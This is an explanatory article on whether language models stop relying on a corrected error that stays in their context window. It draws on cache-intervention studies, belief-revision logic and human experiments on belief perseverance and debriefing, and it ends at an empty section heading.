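# Whether language models can retract errors that remain in their context window

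## What it means to retract an error that stays in the context

A large language model is a program that continues text, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats. The text it can read at a given step is its context window, which includes the instructions, the user's messages, any documents added by the surrounding software, and the model's own earlier replies. Any of this text can contain mistakes, such as a date the user misremembered, outdated information from a web page, or a sum the model got wrong. When someone corrects a mistake, the correction is usually added as a new message at the end, and the mistaken sentence stays where it was. Experiments can measure whether the correction also undoes the mistake's effect on later answers, but this requires a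 clear definition of undoing.

Suppose a traveller uses a chatbot to plan a weekend on an island and writes that the ferry no longer runs on Sundays. The chatbot moves the return trip to Monday and adds a hotel night. Three messages later, the traveller writes that this was wrong and the ferry does run on Sundays. From then on, the context contains the false sentence, the plan built on it, and the correction.

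### How a model reads earlier text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer reads earlier text through a mechanism called attention. In each of its many layers, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The key works roughly as a label, the value as the content behind the label, and the query as a description of what the current position needs. To process the token at position i, the model compares that token's query with the key of every token up to i and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions:

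output(i) = Σ w(i, j) · v(j), summed over all positions j ≤ i

A token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones, so the keys and values of old tokens do not change when new text arrives. Software therefore saves them in a key-value cache. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which each step computes one new query, key and value and reuses all the stored keys and values. Some systems discard part of the cache to save memory, but they choose what to discard by its estimated importance, not by whether it is true.

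A correction therefore adds tokens to the context without changing the stored keys and values of the false sentence, "the ferry no longer runs on Sundays." It can still have a large effect, because the new tokens have their own keys and values, which can draw attention weight away from the false sentence or outweigh its contribution to the output. But in standard attention, the softmax function that produces the weights never returns exactly zero, so the false sentence always keeps some weight.

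Diffusion language models are an exception because they fill in blanked-out positions across a whole passage, whereas the usual kind of model only appends tokens. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes turning a suspect token back into a blank so that the model stops using it as evidence when predicting neighbouring tokens.

### What the positions after the error may carry

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on erasing text from a cache, describes two routes by which the false sentence can influence an answer. A new token can attend to the false sentence itself, and it can also attend to tokens after that sentence, whose states the model computed with the sentence in context. Text before the error is unaffected, because the model computed its states without the error.

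The second route can matter more than the first. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule (cancel an order only if its status is pending) and a status field. Changing the field from pending to shipped changes the right decision from "cancel" to "deny". Li changed the field but recomputed only its own stored states, then scored the result on a scale where 0 means the model decides as if nothing had changed and 1 means it decides as if it had read the new status from the start. Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.028, Gemma-2-9B 0.005 and Mistral-7B 0.137. Recomputing everything after the field brought the score to 1.0. The models had already worked out the decision while reading and stored it on later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks, and they took their answer from there.

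That stored conclusion could still be overridden. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, the same small edit fully recovered the decision, because the model went back to the field as it reasoned. Adding a one-line notice of the change at the end of the context also worked, even with the old status left in place.

In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a history of facts followed by updates and hid the outdated records from attention. In a second condition, they also recomputed everything after those records, so that the later states could no longer carry information from them. This raised accuracy on questions about the current facts from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B and from 86.3% to 93.7% in Qwen3-4B, but the gain in Llama-3.2-3B was too small to tell from zero. Recomputing also cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions about the earlier facts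 from 82.3% to 44.8%. The later states in Qwen3-32B had therefore been holding the old relations, which hurt its answers about current facts and helped its answers about earlier ones.

In both studies the experimenters intervened on the cache. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, instead tested plain corrections, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Ding then measured how strongly each model favoured Thursday over Monday as the next word after "To confirm, the meeting is on". The comparison text put a dinner on Thursday, so that "Thursday" appeared in both texts. In eight of nine open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, the withdrawn value still raised the log-odds of Thursday against Monday by 0.6 to 2.3 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 to 10. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect was reversed. If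 Monday was a thousand times likelier than Thursday to begin with, it would still be a hundred times likelier after a tenfold shift. The result therefore shows that a withdrawn value can still influence a model after a correction, but not that these models would give the wrong day.

Ding also cut the two routes separately. In six of the nine models, the pull remained when the answer could not attend to the old statement, but disappeared when no later position could attend to it. So in these models the old value reached the answer through the later text, including the correction. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B relied more on the direct route.

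Information does not always carry over to later positions, either. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports a test in which the position where the model was about to write a name could attend only to the words around the name's earlier appearance. The model's representations of those words generally did not contain the name. This could be consistent with Li's result if later positions store what the model has worked out from a passage more readily than the exact wording, but nobody has tested that directly on corrected errors.

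### Withdrawing a claim and denying it

None of this settles what the right answer would be once a claim has gone. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, who question a model, withdraw a premise and question it again, give a definition. Let E₀ be the initial evidence, meaning the facts and rules supplied, and let R be the items that someone withdraws. The remaining evidence is

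E₁ = E₀ \ R

that is, E₀ without R. The right answer before the withdrawal is whatever follows from E₀, and the right answer afterwards is whatever follows from E₁, worked out afresh. The two answers may differ, or they may be the same, and the old answer has no standing of its own in the calculation.

Under this definition, withdrawing a claim Q removes it without replacing it. If the traveller had written only "ignore what I said about Sundays, I was guessing", E₁ would contain nothing about Sunday sailings, and the right reply would be to check the timetable. In the actual message, the traveller also asserted the opposite.

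Logicians have kept these two operations apart for decades. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, distinguished contracting a theory to eliminate a proposition from revising it to introduce one. The resulting framework, known as AGM after its three originators, represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that already includes everything following from them. Contraction, written K ÷ p, yields a smaller set that no longer implies p. Revision, written K ∗ p, adds p and drops whatever would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives the formula that links them, the Levi identity:

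K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept a claim that contradicts an existing belief, a reasoner has to give up the old belief and then add the new one. A correction typed into a chat only adds the new claim. The old claim stays in the text, so the model has to discard it again each time it answers.

Contraction is meant to give up as few beliefs as possible, but how few is disputed. AGM's recovery postulate requires that removing p and then adding it back restores every belief held before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Under recovery, the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter would also return, which would be odd because the novel was the only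 reason to hold them.

Whether a conclusion should survive a withdrawal depends on what it was based on, which a plain list of beliefs does not show. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob start with the same beliefs, including that the Liberal Party will back a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these two beliefs independently, while Bob infers the second from the first and from his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. When both learn that the party will not back it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to.

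### Keeping track of what rests on what

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system stores that structure explicitly. It records each statement with its justifications, which are lists of other statements that jointly support it. A statement is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" otherwise. When a premise goes out, the program uses these records to find and recheck every statement that relied on it. A statement stays in if another of its justifications still holds.

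A transformer keeps no such record of which sentence justifies which. Attention weights look a little like one, but they measure how strongly one position drew on another in one layer, which is little evidence of justification. In a further test, Li left the status field unchanged but replaced the stored states after it with states computed under the opposite conclusion. Qwen3-4B and 8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B then made decisions that matched the substituted states rather than the status in their context. A truth maintenance system would have rejected a conclusion with no valid justification. A model can still reconstruct the dependencies by writing out its reasoning, as Qwen3-8B in effect did, but nothing in the architecture makes it do so.

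### Measuring a retraction against a clean baseline

Since a model's reasons are hard to inspect, the practical way to test a retraction is to look at the model's behaviour. A retraction works to the extent that the model's later answers match those it gives to the same questions when the error was never in its context. Li and colleagues set the same goal for erasing text: the model should behave as if the erased passage had never appeared.

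Suppose that the traveller asks the chatbot whether a Sunday return is possible, and that the wrong answer, "no", has these invented probabilities:

| What the context contains | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No false claim (clean baseline) | 0.10 |
| The false claim | 0.90 |
| The false claim and the correction | 0.35 |

The false claim raised the probability of a wrong answer by 0.80, and the correction lowered it by 0.55, removing 0.55 / 0.80, or about 69%, of the effect. Residual influence is the gap between the probability of a wrong answer after the correction and the clean baseline, here 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. The baseline is subtracted because this model would have been wrong one time in ten even without the false claim, so the claim does not account for the whole 0.35.

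Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, use a ratio of the same form to score repairs to a cache after someone edits a document, but they compute it from logarithms of probabilities. This choice changes the percentage (the invented correction removes about 64% of the effect when measured in log-odds), so percentages from different studies are not always comparable. A partial recovery also may not change what the model writes. One of their repair methods achieved a 53% recovery in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but changed the written answer in only one of 34 cases.

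Li and colleagues create the clean context by deleting the faulty passage and keeping the text that follows it. This works for a bad document among other documents, but less well for the ferry conversation, where the later text includes a plan the chatbot would not have written without the false claim. A fair baseline there is a conversation that ran without the false claim from the start. If the correction also supplies the right fact, the baseline should contain that fact too. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of removing an error with the effect of adding new information.

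### Acknowledging, ceasing to use, and repairing

People use "retract" for three things that do not always occur together. The chatbot may acknowledge the error by thanking the traveller and agreeing that the ferry runs on Sundays. It may stop using the error, so that it says yes when the traveller asks about returning on Sunday. It may also correct what it derived from the error, in this case by cancelling the extra hotel night. Acknowledgement is the easiest of these and the weakest evidence of retraction, because polite agreement is the likely next text after almost any complaint.

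Refreshing part of the cache can also stop a model from repeating an error without repairing the answers that depend on it. Mao and colleagues compared questions about an edited fact with questions whose answers depended on that fact indirectly. In the indirect questions, a record gives an entity's alias, and an unedited table further down gives a value for each alias, so changing the alias should change the value the model reports. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, all answering without written reasoning. Every repair method refreshed the edited words plus 32 other positions. On direct questions, every method recovered at least 98% of the lost performance, so a test limited to those questions would have counted them all as successes. On indirect questions, refreshing the 32 positions right after the edit recovered at least 94%, while no other practical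 method recovered more than 53%.

### Retracting too much

A model can also miss the clean baseline by over-retracting, which means dropping a conclusion that other evidence still supports. Suppose two sources in the invented example indicate that the ferry runs on Sundays: a timetable and an email from the harbour office. The traveller then withdraws the timetable because it is last year's. The email remains in E₁, so the right answer is still yes. If the chatbot replies that it has no information about Sunday sailings, it has over-retracted. The clean baseline here is a conversation that contained only the email. If the model answers yes 95% of the time in that conversation and 60% of the time after the withdrawal, the withdrawal has lowered its accuracy by 35 percentage points, even though the model has correctly stopped relying on the timetable.

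Removing text can go too far in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues gave models a record that a task takes 12 hours, then a later record that changed the duration to 18, with the instruction "use the earlier unit". When the researchers hid the whole first record, six of the eight models, all except Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, gave fewer complete answers, some because they lost the unit and others because they did not stop writing. When the researchers hid only the number 12, all eight models answered all 60 questions correctly.

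## Human experiments on beliefs that outlive their evidence

Psychologists compared corrected beliefs with a clean baseline long before language models existed. In a typical experiment, one group receives information and then learns that it was false, while a control group never receives it. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a belief survives after the evidence that produced it is discredited. In the closely related continued influence effect, people use corrected information in later inferences even when they remember the correction.

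### Firefighters and risk

In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard found that false feedback about people's own abilities still influenced them after the researchers revealed that it was false. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross used a question that mattered less to the participants: whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters.

Their first experiment had 70 Stanford students. Ten were a control group, and the other 60 read about two firefighters, one successful and one a failure, along with each man's answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky and a cautious option. The successful man had chosen the risky options in the version half the readers saw, and the cautious ones in the version the rest saw. Each reader then wrote a one-page explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. Two thirds of the readers then learned that the researchers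 had assigned them this link at random, had invented the evidence for it, had shown other students the opposite, and did not know the true relationship.

Finally, all the students anonymously estimated how often good and bad firefighters would pick the risky option in five new dilemmas. The control group, which never learned who had succeeded, expected good firefighters to pick it 19.4 percentage points more often than bad ones. Among students who had read that risk-takers succeed, the difference was 41.8 points without the debriefing and 31.7 with it. Among those who had read the reverse, it was −10.9 without the debriefing and −5.5 with it. The two debriefed groups were therefore still 37.2 points apart, compared with 52.7 for the groups without a debriefing, so about 71% of the gap remained. A complete retraction would have returned both debriefed groups to about 19.4.

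The second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation contributed to this. All the students read the two cases. A third then wrote an explanation before being debriefed, a third were debriefed without writing one, and the rest did neither. The table gives the difference between the students who read that risk-takers succeed and those who read the opposite, calculated from the group averages. The difference would be close to zero after a complete retraction.

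| What the students judged | No debriefing, no explanation | Explanation, then debriefing | Debriefing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices by good minus bad firefighters, overall (points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same for five new dilemmas (points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions for four new trainees (scale from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Between 67% and 84% of the original difference survived the debriefing when participants had written an explanation, compared with 15% to 48% when they had not. The effect of explaining was significant on the three measures combined, but not on the first measure alone. No group wrote an explanation and skipped the debriefing, so writing may have made the belief stronger to begin with, as well as harder to remove.

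The kind of explanation students gave may help explain why their beliefs survived. Some offered a general reason, such as that a cautious firefighter stands by while people die, or that a reckless one endangers everybody. Others only restated which man had given which answers. In the first experiment, beliefs survived better among students who had given a general reason; in the second, the relationship was weaker and not significant. Anderson and colleagues argue that once someone has thought of such a reason, it no longer depends on the two cases, so it continues to support the belief after the cases are discredited. The debriefing also did not prompt students to think of reasons for the opposite view.

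The students seem to have believed the debriefing. In interviews afterwards, all of them described it accurately and none voiced suspicion. Several worried about the experiment on the researchers' behalf. One student who had read that risk-takers succeed warned that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative."

It is harder to say whether the students were wrong to keep the belief. If the case studies made them think of a good reason for it, that reason still counts as evidence after the case studies are discredited. Anderson and colleagues accept this, but point out that random assignment had led similar students to opposite conclusions, which cannot both be true. The procedure therefore produced errors in the group as a whole, though this does not show which students reasoned badly.

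### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1994) named the second phenomenon in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*. They used a story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had written in the 1980s, told in a series of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. In an early message, a police investigator reports that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were in the closet where the fire seems to have begun. In a later message, the same investigator reports that the closet was empty. Other messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes.

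Readers then answer questions that do not mention the closet, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse a claim. The researchers count how many answers depend on paint, gas or careless storage.

*Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) tested the obvious explanation at the time, that readers use a claim to explain other events before it is corrected and may then fail to revise all those conclusions. The study varied when 64 students learned that a closet said to contain paint was empty. Students who knew this from the start drew an average of 1.3 inferences based on carelessly stored materials, compared with 3.5 when the correction came several messages after the claim and 4.0 when it came in the very next message. Correcting the claim sooner did not help, even though over 90% of the students in each correction group remembered the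 correction.

When the correction was immediate, readers learned that the closet was empty before they read about the smoke, explosions and fumes. They had few earlier inferences to revise, so they were probably still using the withdrawn claim to interpret new information. This is roughly similar to a false statement directly influencing a model's answer.

Merely mentioning paint and gas did not have the same effect. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave one group a version in which a shop across the street sold these goods and the closet was empty. Those students drew 1.13 inferences involving paint or gas, compared with 3.40 for students who had read about the closet and its correction. Yet 80% of the shop group could recall what the shop sold. Paint and gas influenced later answers when they could explain the fire.

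If readers return to a discredited cause because they have no other explanation, giving them one should help them stop. Another experiment tested this with 81 students. One group read only the correction, while another also read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and emptied steel drums, which suggested arson. The figures are averages per student.

| What the student read | Inferences from paint or gas | Inferences from arson | Direct references to paint or gas |
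|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a bare correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| An empty closet from the start, and signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The bare correction made almost no difference. Students who also read about signs of arson came close to the last group, which is the right baseline for them because it had the same new fact but never read about the paint. This happened even though fewer of them remembered the correction (75%, compared with 95% after the bare version). A bare denial leaves the explosions and fumes without a cause, and arson supplies one. But although arson changed how these students explained the fire, they still referred directly to the paint and gas about as often as the other students who had read about them.

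Later studies support the general effect more firmly than the advantage of offering an alternative explanation. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated this comparison online with 78 people. Both types of correction reduced references to the paint and gas. The data were inconclusive on whether the alternative worked better than the bare correction and, if anything, slightly favoured no difference.

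Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, used a French translation of the original experiment to compare people who read a false claim and its correction with people who never read the claim. The first group's answers favoured the claim more, by 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original difference of 1.52. With only 44 participants, the uncertainty is large (95% interval 0.08 to 1.29).

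The effect also varies widely between stories. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* (2022) reports that after a plain correction, 65% of readers of the warehouse story acknowledged the correction and still referred to the false claim at least once, compared with 22% of readers of a story about a van crash.

Even a careful reader might mention paint after reading about oily smoke and explosions, and the correction itself may suggest paint. Laurent and colleagues describe two more online experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the control group read only a correction about "a closet reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders", without the original claim. That group referred to the materials as often as the group that read both. Counting references to paint therefore cannot, on its own, show whether readers failed to retract the claim,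 made a reasonable guess, or took the idea from the correction.

### Retractions with a known right answer

Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, in *Retractions* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), designed an experiment in which they could calculate how far a retraction should change someone's mind. A computer picks a "truth ball", which is yellow or blue with equal probability, and puts it in a box with four "noise balls", two of each colour. It then draws one ball at a time and returns it to the box. The participant sees the colour of each ball drawn but not whether it is the truth ball or a noise ball. After each step, the participant moves a slider to show how likely they think it is that the truth ball is yellow.

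A yellow draw is weak evidence that the truth ball is yellow:

P(yellow draw | truth ball is yellow) = 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/2) = 3/5

P(yellow draw | truth ball is blue) = 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5

A yellow draw multiplies the odds by 3/2, so the first one raises the probability from 50% to 60%. A blue draw then brings it back to 50%.

After two draws, the participant gets either a new draw or a check on an earlier draw, which the computer selects at random. If the check reveals that the earlier ball was noise, that is a retraction. (If it reveals the truth ball, the round ends.) Three different histories should then lead to the same answer of 60%:

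- a yellow draw
- a yellow draw and a blue draw, then the news that the blue ball was noise
- a yellow draw, a blue draw and another yellow draw

Comparing the second history with the first tests whether a retraction returns people's beliefs to the clean baseline. Comparing it with the third tests whether people give a retraction as much weight as new evidence that should shift their beliefs equally.

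Participants responded too little to retractions in both comparisons. Across the 366 participants in the main version, an ordinary draw moved beliefs by 7.4 percentage points on average. After a retraction, beliefs were still 3.2 points from where they stood when the draw had never occurred, and they had moved 3.7 points less than after an equivalent new draw. On the log-odds scale, where a correct response to one draw counts as 1, people moved by 1.081 after a new draw. The shortfall for a retraction was 0.586 in the first comparison and 0.603 in the second, both about 55% of the response to a new draw. Results were very similar in samples from two recruitment platforms, collected several years apart.

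This design leaves little room for motives or prior opinions to affect the answers. Participants had no political or personal stake in the colour of a ball, had a better chance of the larger payment when their answers were more accurate, and knew that the starting odds were even. Because the computer chose at random which draw to check, a retraction also gave no reason to doubt or trust the other draws. Retractions in ordinary life often do give such a reason. If fact-checkers examine only dubious reports, the reports they don't retract deserve more trust, so a careful reasoner may appear to be still influenced by a retracted report.

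A general bias in handling evidence cannot explain the result either. Suppose someone always overreacts or always underreacts to evidence, and so reports f(p) instead of the correct probability p, where f rises with p. All three histories have the same p, so this person should give the same wrong answer to each. The argument also extends to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that agrees with one's current view. Participants showed that bias with new draws but the opposite pattern with retractions.

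Gonçalves and colleagues ruled out several other explanations by varying the experiment. The earlier draws stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them. The shortfall was no smaller when people reported a belief only at the end of the round, which counts against the idea that using evidence makes it hard to give up. It also remained when a round contained a single draw followed by its retraction. Telling participants that they "should ignore" the noise ball did not significantly improve their answers.

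Gonçalves and colleagues propose that people respond less to retractions because retractions are harder to reason about. A coloured draw is evidence about the truth ball by itself, but the news that a ball was noise becomes evidence only when the participant combines it with that ball's colour. People took 6 to 10% longer to respond to retractions, made larger errors and gave more variable answers. They did better when the computer retracted the latest draw and they could simply return to their previous belief. Their beliefs then moved about 35 to 40% less than after an equivalent draw, compared with 50 to 55% less across all retractions. These results fit the explanation, but slow and variable answers are signs of difficulty in general and do not prove that the extra step causes it.

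### Which explanations could apply to a language model

The idea that self-generated explanations outlive their evidence needs the least adaptation to apply to language models. In people, the explanation stays in memory. In a chat, it can be part of the text, like the traveller's Monday plan. A model can also carry a conclusion forward without writing it down, as in Li's cancel-or-deny test. This idea doesn't require a self-image, but it does require something derived from the error. It therefore cannot explain the shortfall when a single coloured draw is immediately retracted, at least if people build no explanation from one ball.

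Explanations based on human memory apply only partly to language models. Laurent and colleagues describe one in which the false claim competes with its correction. Cues in a question bring back the claim automatically, and the person must retrieve the correction strongly enough to suppress it. A model that reads its whole history at every step cannot forget a correction in this way while the correction is still in the window. But it can give the correction too little attention weight compared with the old claim, which could affect its answer in much the same way. In the fire experiments, people also returned to a discredited cause when they had no other. A model asked what caused the explosions might do the same, because a bare denial leaves paint and gas as the most detailed candidates in its context. If so, a correction that supplies the true cause should work better than one that only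 withdraws the false one.

Even a model with perfect access to its history could have difficulty reasoning about information that concerns earlier information. A bare "ignore what I said" has no effect until the model connects it to the earlier sentence. The ball experiment is the closest human parallel, since participants had the full record in front of them and still updated too little. Models may fail for a different reason, though, because the human evidence consists of delays and noisy judgements, whereas a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token at a given context length unless it writes out extra steps. If the parallel holds, written reasoning should help, and so should a correction that states the current fact directly.

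Explanations based on self-image, such as a wish to appear consistent or to avoid the discomfort of having been wrong, depend most on being human. Anderson and colleagues thought this kind of explanation unlikely for their firefighter study, partly because students had only described the pattern in two case files and had not committed themselves to a view. The effect also appeared in the ball experiment, where even less was at stake. A transformer's calculations do not require these motives, but a model trained on human writing may still learn to produce text that defends an earlier answer, because people often write that way.

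## Which debriefing methods work on people

Psychologists who deceive people in experiments are expected to correct the deception afterwards, usually through a debriefing in which the researcher reveals what was false. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, traces the first published use of the word "debriefing" in psychology to Stanley Milgram, who in 1964 defended his obedience experiments partly by pointing out that he had debriefed the participants. In 1977 the psychologist Frederick Tesch complained that his colleagues credited debriefing with an "eraser function" without evidence that it had one. Some researchers have since tested whether it does by giving people the same false information and varying only the correction.

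### Explaining the bias along with the falsehood

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) tested 60 high-school girls and 144 undergraduate women in two experiments. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, a task that, as Anderson and colleagues later described it, supposedly measured social sensitivity and empathy. The researchers then told them they had succeeded or failed, regardless of how they had done.

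Some participants received no debriefing. Others received an outcome debriefing, in which the researchers told them that the feedback was false and randomly assigned. A third group received a process debriefing, which also explained how beliefs based on false feedback can persist after people learn that it is false. Participants then estimated their real ability. After an outcome debriefing, those told they had succeeded still rated themselves higher than those told they had failed. The process debriefing generally removed these false self-perceptions.

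In the second experiment, observers watched a participant receive the feedback and overheard the debriefing. After an outcome debriefing, they too kept much of their first impression of her ability. Their own self-image was not at stake, so a wish to protect one's self-image can't be the whole explanation, though it may still play a part. Miketta describes a later study by Guenther and Alicke in which observers and recipients held on to retracted praise equally, but observers held on to retracted criticism more than the people criticised did. Ross and colleagues' conclusion about process debriefing concerned self-perceptions, so it does not show that the method also corrects observers' impressions.

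It is also unclear whether the process debriefing changed participants' beliefs or only their answers. It told them about a bias they could correct for, but it also showed them which answers the researchers would consider biased. Someone who had been told she failed could raise her estimate to avoid seeming biased while still suspecting that she was bad at the task.

McFarland, Cheam and Buehler repeated the experiment in 2007 and, in Miketta's account, again found that an outcome debriefing failed and a process debriefing did better. They also tried a revised outcome debriefing, in which they told participants that the feedback was false and that the test measured nothing. This worked better than the process debriefing, and it was the only version that stopped participants from dwelling on the test. McFarland and colleagues suspected that people who hear only that their score was fake wonder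 what their real score was, and use the fake one as a starting point for guessing. Once they know that the test was meaningless, they have no real score to guess. The alternative cause in Johnson and Seifert's fire story may have helped for a related reason, since readers no longer needed the false claim to explain the fire.

### Warning people in advance

*The Transparency of Denial* (Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff, 1985) reports that false feedback influenced participants' later judgements even when they were told beforehand that it would be false. If people hold on to a false claim because they have already based other beliefs on it, the warning should have prevented this. Wegner and colleagues argue that a denial is "transparent": to understand the statement "you did not fail", a person has to think about having failed, and that thought can affect a judgement even when the person accepts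 the denial.

A study by Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), which Miketta describes, supports the same conclusion. Participants played Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players soon stop throwing them the ball. Being left out seemed to hurt about as much when participants knew from the start that the other players were a computer program as when they believed they were playing with people.

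Advance warnings look more effective in memory research. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, summarise this research as showing that warnings given before misleading information generally work better than warnings given afterwards. The results may differ because someone who has watched a crime and expects misleading questions can compare each detail with what she saw, while someone who receives a score on an unfamiliar test has nothing to compare it with. She can be warned to disregard the score, but the warning leaves her with nothing to use in its place.

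### Naming the falsehood

Greenspan and Loftus also ran two experiments on how long the effects of a debriefing last. Participants watched a 45-second video in which a thief steals a wallet and a woman in a gray jacket shouts at a man. Some of them then answered leading questions that mentioned a red jacket and a stolen camera. In the first experiment, with 373 students, the researchers read the misled group a typical debriefing. It said that the study had contained misinformation and explained why the deception was necessary. About five days later, 75% of those who had accepted the red jacket still chose it, as did 63% of those who had accepted the camera. The debriefing did have some effect, since the misled group had become somewhat less confident in its answers.

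The second experiment, with 439 students, compared no debriefing, the typical debriefing and an enhanced one. In the enhanced version, the researchers explained how memory errors arise, described their consequences when eyewitnesses identify the wrong person, and reassured participants that such errors are normal. They also told participants that the camera was a false detail but deliberately didn't mention the jacket. The table shows how many of the people who initially accepted each false detail still chose it about eight days later.

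| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red jacket (never named as false) | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Stolen camera (named only in the enhanced debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |

The 18% is not far above the 10% of people who had resisted the camera at first but chose it a week later after the same debriefing. By then the enhanced group's answers about the stolen item no longer differed significantly from those of people who had never read the misleading questions. The enhanced group had also read how memory errors arise, but this had almost no effect on their answers about the jacket. A general explanation of the bias was therefore not enough when people didn't know which of their memories it applied to. In the suicide-note experiments, participants knew which feedback was false, which may be why an explanation could help there. Greenspan and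 Loftus had no group that was told the camera was false without also getting the explanation, so naming the falsehood may account for the whole effect.

A debriefing can change what people believe without removing the false memory. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment by Otgaar and colleagues (2013), who led people to remember a childhood balloon ride that never happened and then debriefed them. Over half of those who had formed the false memory gave it up. Another 38% believed in the ride less but still remembered it. One of them accepted his father's word that there had been no ride but added, "But I really still have images of the balloon." Only one person still both believed in the ride and remembered it. A researcher who asked only about belief would count most of these debriefings as successes.

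Debriefing can also affect how people respond to other falsehoods. *Fool me twice* (2020) reports a follow-up of 630 people six months after they had seen fabricated political news stories and been debriefed. According to Greenspan and Loftus, these people were less likely to fall for other fake stories later.

### When people accept the correction and still feel worse

Miketta tested the revised outcome debriefing on deceptions that matter more to people than a suicide-note test. In the first of five studies, one group of students took what they believed was an intelligence test that predicted academic success. The 12 word puzzles were so hard that students solved an average of 1.25, while a fake journal article reported an average of 7.2. A comparison group tried easy puzzles, supposedly to help with a pilot study. Half of each group read the debriefing before answering questions about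 themselves, and the other half read it afterwards. Students who had taken the hard test learned that it was not an intelligence test and did not predict academic success, that the published average was false, and that they had been given the hard puzzles at random. They had to tick a box to confirm that they understood.

The debriefing made no detectable difference. Students rated their intelligence and ability against the average student's on a seven-point scale. Those who had taken the hard test rated themselves 0.56 points below the comparison group without a debriefing and 0.61 points below it with one. Their mood and their confidence in their own performance showed the same pattern.

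In three later studies, students instead received ratings from two invented participants, who called them unlikeable and unattractive. The fifth used the puzzles again. In two of the studies, Miketta also tried having a trained experimenter give the debriefing in person, and having students write about a time when they had helped someone. Neither restored their mood or self-esteem. Miketta pooled the four studies that measured well-being and found that the false feedback lowered it by 0.65 standard deviations before a debriefing and 0.55 after one. Among students given the false feedback, well-being was 0.22 standard deviations higher in those who received the written debriefing than in those who did not (95% interval 0.01 to 0.42).

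Two further studies, with 85 and 92 students, used Cyberball, a virtual ball-tossing game. Afterwards, the researchers told students that the other players had never existed, and those who had been left out confirmed that nobody had really excluded them. The left-out students still reported less positive and more negative mood than students who had received their share of throws, and the difference was about as large as without a debriefing.

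But mood is weak evidence of whether a retraction worked. Someone can fully accept that no one excluded her and still feel bad after four minutes of a game in which she almost never got the ball. The students with the hard puzzles had spent four minutes failing at them, and no debriefing could undo that experience. Sherman and Kim (2002), also described by Miketta, found a similar gap between belief and feeling in a milder setting. They taught people false positive or negative meanings for Chinese characters and then gave them the true, neutral meanings. People remembered the true meanings but still preferred the characters they had first learned with positive ones.

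The students' ratings of their own intelligence are harder to explain in this way, because they are judgements about a fact. They suggest that the revised outcome debriefing does not always remove a false belief, even when it names every falsehood and the person confirms that they understood, though a low mood may also have made students judge themselves more harshly. Miketta's follow-up questionnaires, completed a day or more later in some studies, provide weaker evidence because students used them to rate their feelings about the study and, in some cases, the experimenter, and people have good reason to dislike a study that deceived and insulted them.

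### Rebutting a chatbot's claims one by one

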